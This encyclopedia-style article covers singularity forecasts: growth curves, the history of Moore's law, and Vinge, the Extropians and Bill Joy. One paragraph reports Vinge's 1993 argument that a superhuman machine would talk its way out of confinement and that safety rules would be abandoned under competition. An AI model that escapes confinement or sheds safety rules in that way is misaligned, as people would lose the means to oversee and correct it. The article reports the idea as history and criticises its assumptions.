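# The Singularity and exponential technology in Silicon Valley futurism

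## Exponential growth, S-curves and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Since the 1980s, many entrepreneurs, engineers and writers in and around Silicon Valley have linked this idea to the claim that technology improves exponentially. Together, the two ideas imply that exponential improvement, if it continues long enough, will reach a point after which life becomes unrecognizable. The best-known versions of this forecast come from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2026, the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

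Whether the forecast follows depends on the kind of curve, and on which of several things a speaker means by "singularity".

### Exponential growth and the missing knee

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its speed of growth is proportional to its size, and its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is constant. Savings at 7 per cent interest double about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. If x₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time, the value after time t is x₀ × 2^(t/d). Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024, and twenty by about a million.

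On an ordinary chart such growth soon runs off the top of the page, so engineers usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). An exponential then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Any lasting change in the growth rate bends the line. But the scale also compresses large differences, which can hide the start of a bend.

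On a chart with linear axes, an exponential curve looks nearly flat and then seems to turn sharply upward. Kurzweil called this turn the "knee of the curve" and placed the present in it. A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), replied that exponential curves have no knees. Where the turn appears depends on the chart's scale. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a ten-year plot looks flat until about year 7, while a twenty-year plot, with its axis stretched to a million, looks flat until about year 17. The two charts have the same shape because the second decade is the first multiplied by 1,024. One could define a knee as the point where the curve climbs by one unit per year, about six months in, but changing the definition to one unit per month moves the knee to about four years in. The apparent turn always sits a few doublings from the right-hand edge, so people in any year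 who plot the curve up to their own day will see a recent turn, and seeing it is not evidence that they live at a turning point.

### The S-curve

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out that even settling other star systems would not sustain exponential growth, because the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Knowledge is a less clear case, since nobody knows whether the number of useful facts is finite.

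The simplest model of growth that meets a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Growth is proportional to the current size x and to the room left below a ceiling K: dx/dt = r·x·(K − x), where r is a constant. While x is much smaller than K, K − x is nearly constant, so growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when x is half of K, then slows as x levels off near K.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One keeps growing exponentially, and the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

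| Year | Pure exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The exponential and the S-curve differ by 3 per cent in year 5 and by 11 per cent in year 7. On a logarithmic chart ten centimetres high, running from 1 to 1,000, the year 7 gap is less than two millimetres. By then the S-curve's yearly growth factor has fallen from 2 to about 1.9, a change that ordinary noise in the data could easily hide. By year 10 the exponential is twice the S-curve. Early data therefore barely distinguish the two, however well a straight line fits them on a logarithmic chart. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a million, delays the halfway point only from year 10 to year 20.

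Sceptics of exponential forecasts often say that every exponential is really an S-curve. They are probably right, but this leaves open when the curve will bend. In an online discussion titled *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant said that predictions of when a particular exponential will bend are usually far off. Another replied that a model without the bend is still worse, because it leads people to act as if growth will never end. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says that when the mechanism behind a trend is unknown, the median guess for how much longer it will last should be the time since it last changed. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is as likely to be in the first half of the trend's life as in the second. The logistic curve above passes its halfway point at about year 10, but the rule puts the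 bend at year 6 if applied in year 3 and at year 14 if applied in year 7. The rule is hard to improve on without knowing the mechanism, but it is very imprecise.

### Growth that reaches infinity at a date

In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a function is no longer well-behaved, for instance because it becomes infinite. An exponential function has no such point. It grows without limit, but its value is finite at every date.

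Some kinds of growth reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The simplest formula is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is the date of the singularity. If T is year 10, the quantity starts at 0.1 and doubles to 0.2 by year 5, to 0.4 by year 7.5 and to 0.8 by year 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on). In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take forever. On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, the logistic curve flattens, and this curve, a hyperbola, bends upward until it is vertical.

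If a quantity A grows according to dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r determines the kind of growth. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, because each gain makes the next one a little more than proportionally easier, A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that economists call exponential growth a knife-edge solution, because nothing obvious holds r at exactly 1. Growth proportional to A·log(A) falls between the exponential and infinite cases. It is doubly exponential, so A outgrows any plain exponential but stays finite at every date.

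According to Sandberg, the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and conclude that only the exponential case is plausible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. It may describe present growth well and break down near the singularity, where factors outside the model take over. Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the singularity, also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, and did not predict a mathematical singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) presents a model in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date and finds today's exponential trends fully consistent with it, so present data will not settle the question.

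World population followed such a formula until about 1970. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which found that population from the year 1 to 1958 fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity on the date in the title. With the rounded constants given in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), the formula is about 215 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026. It gives 2.2 billion people for 1926, close to the real figure, but more than 21 billion for 2016, when the real figure was about 7.5 billion. On 13 November 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive. Bellina and colleagues also caution that real populations and inventories grow in finite steps, and that a model with such steps can grow explosively without ever reaching infinity at a particular date. The singularity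 appears only when the modeller replaces the steps with a smooth curve.

### Adams, von Neumann and Good

The idea that history might follow such a curve is older than computing. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) names the American historian Henry Adams as an overlooked forerunner. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904, Adams measured progress by coal. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then applied the same rate to steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835. Adams thought this figure accurate enough, though he cited no engine of 1835 to check it against. For the eighteenth century he assumed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years and said the exact period hardly mattered.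 He concluded that every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

Adams complained, fairly, that men of science had assumed for fifty years that the acceleration could not last, even though it had. Yet he also allowed that the human mind might reach a limit of growth, as a vegetable does, in which case its growth would follow an S-curve.

Adams went on to calculate a date in a 1909 essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the one before. The "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The "electric" phase would last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and the "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase had another century to run, the limit would fall in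 about 2025. The arithmetic is unsound because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, so the electric phase would last 60, or five years. Repeated square roots also shrink towards 1 rather than 0, so the series has no end date, and Adams got one only by stopping after the ethereal phase. He was unsure what the limit would mean, and suggested both a long stationary period and a transformation as surprising as that of the worm into the butterfly.

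The word "singularity" enters this history through a friend's memory of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam does not date it or say which of the two men chose the word, and he mentions neither a growth rate nor intelligent machines. He does write that von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War were remarkably good, but that he wrongly expected a new calamity almost immediately after it.

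The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that writers usually date to 1965. He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

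Unlike Adams's argument, Good's does not depend on a trend line. It also doesn't specify how large or how fast each improvement is. If each generation of machines gains half as much as the one before, improvement continues forever but never passes a ceiling. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified his own assumptions in a model that Sandberg reconstructs. In the model, machines that reach human level join the community of computer scientists, and the larger that community is, the faster the cost of computing falls. The result is a finite-time singularity, less than five years away at one level of spending on AI, about eleven years away at a tenth of that level, and more than twenty-one years away at a hundredth. These dates depend on the assumed feedback, and a different rule for how research effort turns into progress would give slower growth or a plateau.

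### One word, several meanings

By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature, writers were using "technological singularity" in nine senses, often several at once.

| Meaning | What the word refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology |
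| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The arrival of minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | A point past which present knowledge cannot foresee events |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, such as a successor to humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
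| Inflexion point | The middle of an S-curve, where acceleration turns into slowing |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time |

He sorts most uses of "singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Any of the three can occur without the others, though people tend to speak as if they always occur together.

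Technology can accelerate for decades while humans do all the designing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge remarked that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In a model that Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low base while human intelligence stays constant. Observers notice little until the machines enter the narrow human range and soon pass it, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump from a human vantage point.

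Anyone who extends a trend through the singularity and describes life afterwards is denying that the singularity is a prediction horizon. A prediction horizon can also arise without a superhuman mind. In a model by Kay Hamacher, supply and demand set prices in successive rounds. For some settings the prices become chaotic, so small uncertainties multiply and forecasts fail after a certain time. The inflexion-point sense of "singularity" is close to the opposite of accelerating change, because it places the singularity where the acceleration ends. In the worked example above, that is just before year 10.

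Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, considers the term more coherent than this. He argues that all careful versions of the idea share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and that the metaphor comes from black holes rather than mathematics. No outside observer can see inside a black hole, so the metaphor suits the idea of a prediction horizon, but it fits Ulam's sentence less well because "essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of functions and both men in the conversation were mathematicians. Eden's own survey also includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because he thinks the next step would matter no more than earlier ones in cosmic history.

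Which evidence is relevant depends on the meaning of "singularity". Data on past growth, such as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, can support or weaken a claim of accelerating change. Sandberg judges that such data probably cannot do the same for an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to develop from an existing trend.

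## Moore's law: from an observation to an industry target

Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the California chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor before co-founding Intel, drew the chart that later forecasters imitated most. In an internal paper, he drew a line through five data points. The points came from chips developed between 1959 and 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. *Electronics* magazine printed an edited version of the paper in April 1965.

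### What Moore counted

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors (electronic switches) and other components. A packaged chip costs about the same to make with ten components as with twenty, so at first, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But the more components a chip has, the more likely it is that a defect will ruin it. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore estimated this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

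That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. He predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which matches sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959. He also checked that the forecast was physically possible. At the dimensions manufacturers already used, 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch.

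Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 since 1959 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Together they explained a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Because little wasted surface remained, he expected cleverness to contribute only one more factor of four and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Extending the past trend would not have revealed this slowdown. His figures roughly support the prediction, since without cleverness the same sixteen years would have brought just over nine doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

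Moore was partly lucky. In a history of the law based partly on interviews with Moore, Mollick (2006) found that the forecast relied on a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which Moore knew was coming. The device failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the growth rate dropped almost at once instead of around 1980. It still settled near the two-year doubling Moore had predicted.

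Mollick also found that the trend was less regular than its reputation suggests. The quantity that doubled kept changing, and Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips for 1965 to 1968. Moore was charting the limit of what was possible, and few products of those years came near it. In 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reused the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* without explaining this, and readers took it for a record of chips in general.

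| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | About 2 years, by 1980 |
| Mollick's measurement, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | 26 months |
| Popular version | Computer performance | 18 months |

The 18-month figure is usually attributed to Intel executive David House, who reasoned that transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous. It described computers fairly well for a long time. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. But House's claim differs from Moore's, and it later failed for a different reason.

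### How the trend became a schedule

Moore told Mollick that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around it" in 1975. But the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool for pushing innovation inside Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and beating competitors. Both may be right, since a company can plan around a trend before the rest of its industry does.

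Competition from Japan then made it hard for companies to depart from this pace. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips. Their main target was dynamic memory, a standardised product that sold mostly on price. Unit costs fell steeply as production grew, so the first company to market with a new generation could undercut later entrants. For the 64-kilobit generation, several American companies tried to get ahead by introducing techniques meant for the next one, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world market for dynamic memory. Mollick concludes that competition hurt companies that moved ahead of the curve as well as those that fell behind it.

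Chip makers also depended on their suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, etching machines and testing equipment, and suppliers have to start work on these years before anyone can order them. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Fairchild and Intel kept their own researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range research to others. Responsibility for that research gradually spread to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. Moore's law gave these groups a common target, which they needed because none of them knew all of the others' plans.

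Intel had a particular interest in this because it could keep pace with Moore's law only if its suppliers did. Lécuyer describes Moore and his closest associates promoting the law throughout the industry and helping to set up its roadmaps. The American trade association drew up the first national roadmap in 1992, and associations from Europe and Asia joined an international version at the end of the decade. The roadmap covered about the next fifteen years. For each future generation of chips, it listed the dimensions the industry would have to reach, so that suppliers could design machines for chips that did not yet exist. It also marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

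Customers planned by the same dates. In a chapter of Disco and van der Meulen's 1998 collection, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe companies using the law to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips of the predicted capacity. Laboratories worked harder when they risked missing a date, and governments paid subsidies to help their national companies keep up. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising technology*, van Lente called this the conversion of promises into requirements.

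### Expectation and physics

On this evidence, many historians and sociologists describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the clearest example of how such a prophecy works in *Knowing Machines*, where he discusses supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast supercomputers were improving, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he set out to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert said that new components would supply a factor of four, so the designer used several processors at once to gain the remaining factor of 2.5. The expected rate also limited ambition, because aiming much higher would have meant more cost and more risk of failure than managers would accept.

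The idea that Moore's law became an industry target appeals to historians partly because the alternative, that technical change has its own momentum, is uncomfortable. In the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, the historian Paul Ceruzzi admits that he finds the law unnerving. Historians of technology generally hold that politics and culture shape technical change, yet the upheavals of the 1960s did not alter the curve. A shared target could explain that steadiness without such momentum.

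The physical account starts from Moore's remark in his 1965 article that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule for shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion, for example to 0.7 of their former values.

- Its area falls to about half (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on the chip.
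- It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each transistor uses about half the power, even at the higher speed, so the doubled number produces no more heat than before.

Shrinking transistors improved cost, speed and power use together, without the usual engineering trade-offs, so manufacturers had good reason to do it whether or not they had heard of Moore. Despite its title, Derek Jones's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) similarly argues that separate economic incentives would have kept transistors shrinking. But Jones argues that shrinking alone would not have kept chips growing more complex. Without software to automate design, the need for ever more engineers would have stopped that growth in the early 1980s, at around 150,000 transistors per chip.

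The timing of events helps to separate the two accounts. The fastest growth, a doubling every year, came before most of the industry was planning by the law, so a shared expectation cannot explain it. Competition and roadmaps explain a good deal of the later steadiness, since there is no physical reason for a new generation of chips every two or three years rather than every four. It is hard to say how much of that was belief in the law and how much was ordinary rivalry, because a company racing to sell memory chips first would have hurried anyway.

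The industry also expected clock speed to keep rising and planned accordingly. The 2001 edition of the roadmap projected that chips would run at about 29 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in 2016, but they never came close. MacKenzie had already written that many technological predictions fail and that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. An agreed schedule can set the pace only of improvements that physics permits and customers will pay for.

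Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, puts more weight on the technology itself. On his blog, The Technium, he describes a 1950s curve of rising vehicle speeds that pointed to a Moon landing decades earlier than even enthusiasts expected. Kelly asks whether such a curve is self-fulfilling or reveals a trend rooted in technology. The example also shows the danger of trusting the curve, because astronauts have travelled hardly any faster since 1969.

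### What ended, and when

Clock speed was the first measure to stop growing exponentially. It doubled about every 2.7 years between 1978, when Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz, and late 2004, when the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, whereas the earlier growth rate would have taken it past 600,000.

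Clock speeds levelled off because chip voltages could not keep falling. A transistor designed for a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises steeply as the voltage falls. By about 2005 chips were running at around one volt and could not go much lower. Under Dennard's rule, if the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor at a faster clock saves no power, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Manufacturers kept clock speeds nearly constant and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The additional processors speed up only work that a program can divide into parts. The historian Thomas Misa (2019) dates Moore's law itself from 1975 to 2005.

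Transistor density kept rising, but more slowly. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that a new generation was taking closer to two and a half years than two, and the next one took about five. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, and a broader roadmap from the engineering society IEEE replaced it. By then only four companies were still making the most advanced chips, so there were fewer plans to coordinate.

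TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. (Such names no longer refer to the size of any part.) TSMC says that, for a typical mix of circuits, density is about 15 per cent higher than in the previous process, which was two years older. At that pace, density would take about ten years to double. One generation is too little to establish a trend, but including the one before it still gives a doubling time of more than eight years.

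Manufacturers can still quickly increase the number of transistors in a product by joining pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, which exceeds Moore's law's doubling every two years only because Blackwell combines two large chips in one package. Each of those chips has 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100.

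Cost, Moore's original subject, has improved least. According to figures presented in 2023 by Milind Shah, a Google engineer, the cost per transistor had stayed roughly flat since the generation of about 2012. With a 15 per cent gain in density, a transistor becomes cheaper only if the price of a silicon wafer rises by less than 15 per cent, and press estimates for TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers in 2025 ranged from 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent above the price of the previous process. Memory prices also rose sharply from late 2025, but this was due to a shortage caused by demand from AI data centres, so it is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

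### Planning for the hardware to come

By then, entrepreneurs had learned from decades of falling prices to design for the hardware that would exist when a product went on sale. Chetan Murthy, a programmer commenting on an essay about Silicon Valley, attributes a blunt version of this rule to the database pioneer Jim Gray, who he says advised finding something expensive whose price will soon collapse and building a business that uses far too much of it. Murthy adds that many later successes, such as Uber, owed little to this strategy and more to driving out competitors.

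*Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (Karpf, 2023) describes how a rule about chips grew into a belief about technology in general. In the 1990s the writer George Gilder expected telecommunications to follow a similar law, which Karpf thinks was a mistake. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman published a manifesto called "Moore's Law for Everything". Karpf thinks the belief has lasted longer than the evidence for it. Readers of *Wired* in the 1990s could wait a couple of years and buy a better computer for half the price, whereas the iPhone 15 cost about the same as the iPhone 14 and differed mainly in its charging port.

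Investors have continued to plan around Moore's law by defining it more broadly. In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson uses Kurzweil's version, which extends the trend back to machines built before the chip, and calls another twenty years of it the best assumption for business planning. This version covers computation in general, so it could continue even if progress in silicon stalled, but a company still has to buy the chips available when it launches.

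Suppose a product needs $400 worth of chips today and will go on sale in three years. If costs halve every eighteen months, the designer can budget $100 for them, and if they halve every two years, about $141. If costs fall only as fast as density rose between TSMC's last two processes, and wafer prices don't rise, the chips will still cost about $324.

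## Vinge, the Extropians and the Singularity Institute, 1983 to 2013

The chip industry's roadmaps covered about fifteen years. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, extended the same hardware trend by thirty years and concluded that it led to minds more intelligent than human ones. Between 1983 and 2013 this idea passed from magazines and novels to a mailing list, and then to an institute with wealthy donors and an annual conference.

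### Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a 900-word opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the piece's main passage. Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Eden is therefore right about where the metaphor came from, at least in Vinge's case.

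For Vinge this was partly a professional problem. A novelist who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for readers to follow the plot. In his later space novels, he divided the galaxy into zones that limit how advanced technology can become, a device he described to Strange Horizons as a "gimmick".

The *Omni* piece did not explain how the greater intelligences would come about. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge held at the time that nobody could yet predict the process and that it was unimportant. He was more specific ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He named four possible routes:

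- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman mind;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware. Vinge relied on the hardware trend described in *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same forecast for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

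To get from a hardware trend to a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely about this. Vinge describes a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes about twenty years and closing the larger takes about sixty-six, so parity would come in 2012 or 2058. Most participants expected it within ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. But Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, and his window allows little time for the delay this implies, since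 he thought that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

Vinge also argued that nobody could see past the event. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and would create even more capable minds at shorter intervals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Later in the paper, he still described some features of these minds, which could be copied and merged and could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows.

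The 1993 paper also contains an argument from competition, which Fisher and Severini identify as new. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. Vinge also rejected milder precautions. He argued that confinement would fail because people locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could talk their way out. Built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would then prefer the unrestricted version. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will, and he counted human extinction among the possible results.

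The competition argument doesn't depend on an exponential curve, but it does depend on the assumption that rivals cannot reach and enforce an agreement. Like an industry roadmap, it can also help bring about what it predicts, because a government that believes restraint is hopeless has little reason to try it.

Vinge considered whether people might instead amplify their own intelligence, for example by working in teams with computers or through the internet. He thought this would probably be easier than pure AI. He had hoped it would be safer too, but ended up unsure, because he thought it might create a sinister elite and that a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human, whose ancestors had fought to survive.

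Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but heat was the cause, and design software kept up. In 2007 he gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco on the possibility that no singularity would happen.

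### The Extropians

The first group to organise around such ideas came from southern California. Max O'Connor, who grew up in Bristol, was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He then moved to Los Angeles to take a doctorate in philosophy and renamed himself Max More to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static", according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In 1988, he and another student, who went by T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. The first issue had a print run of fifty, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

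Extropy was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Nobody could measure this combination of qualities or plot it on a chart. Like Vinge, the Extropians expected radical change, but their movement was about what people should want from it: much longer lives, better brains, settlements in space and, eventually, minds transferred from bodies to computers.

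They also wanted much less government. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's case for a society without a state, alongside books on nanotechnology and robots. It also warns that enforced equality of outcome leads to stagnation. In *The Tomorrow People*, More told the journalist Jim McClellan (1995) that the remedy for pollution was to make the oceans and the air private property, since owners would charge anyone who polluted them. He thought research on self-organising systems, which can become ordered without anyone in charge, supported free markets. People who expect technology to abolish death and think regulation slows technology down have an unusually strong reason to oppose regulation.

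McClellan asked whether only the rich would benefit, and More replied that the gains would trickle down to everyone. Goertzel, who knew several members and was friends with one, doubted that the movement took this promise seriously. He quoted a 1993 interview in which Moravec, whom the Extropians admired, said that it didn't matter what people do, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought the tension between More's benevolence and Moravec's indifference was both the movement's main weakness and a source of its energy.

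In 1991 an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for a person who believes in a singularity. It later came to mean someone who works to bring one about. Not all Extropians used "singularity" as Vinge did. An early version of their FAQ defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. This is the midpoint of an S-curve, even though the group was committed to boundless progress.

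The movement was tiny. In early 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people on the mailing list, and found the Extropy Institute working out of More's apartment and barely covering its costs. The movement's influence came through the people on the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Assange mostly read without posting, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. In a comment published by Roots of Progress, More credits the programmer Hal Finney and several other Extropians with creating Bitcoin. The evidence doesn't go that far, though Finney was certainly a Bitcoin pioneer. More also remarks, a little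 ruefully, that all this came before Silicon Valley gave millions to the organisations that grew out of the movement.

In September 1998 list members debated Vinge's central claim with him. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) begins with Finney asking whether people could understand "posthumans", beings as far above humans as humans are above simpler creatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer who had just turned nineteen, wrote two of the later posts.

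### Joy's warning

Many technologists outside this circle first encountered the argument in a magazine article that opposed it. Bill Joy, who wrote the article, was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that his alarm began in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, after he and Kurzweil had spoken at a conference run by George Gilder. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious, and he gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. It included a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines until they could no longer turn them off. Joy thought the passage had some merit, then discovered that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people.

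Joy accepted the forecast. He had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. Recent work on circuits made of single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years, though such circuits never replaced the printed transistor. He wrote that by 2030 personal computers could be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, so Joy was using the popular version of the law.

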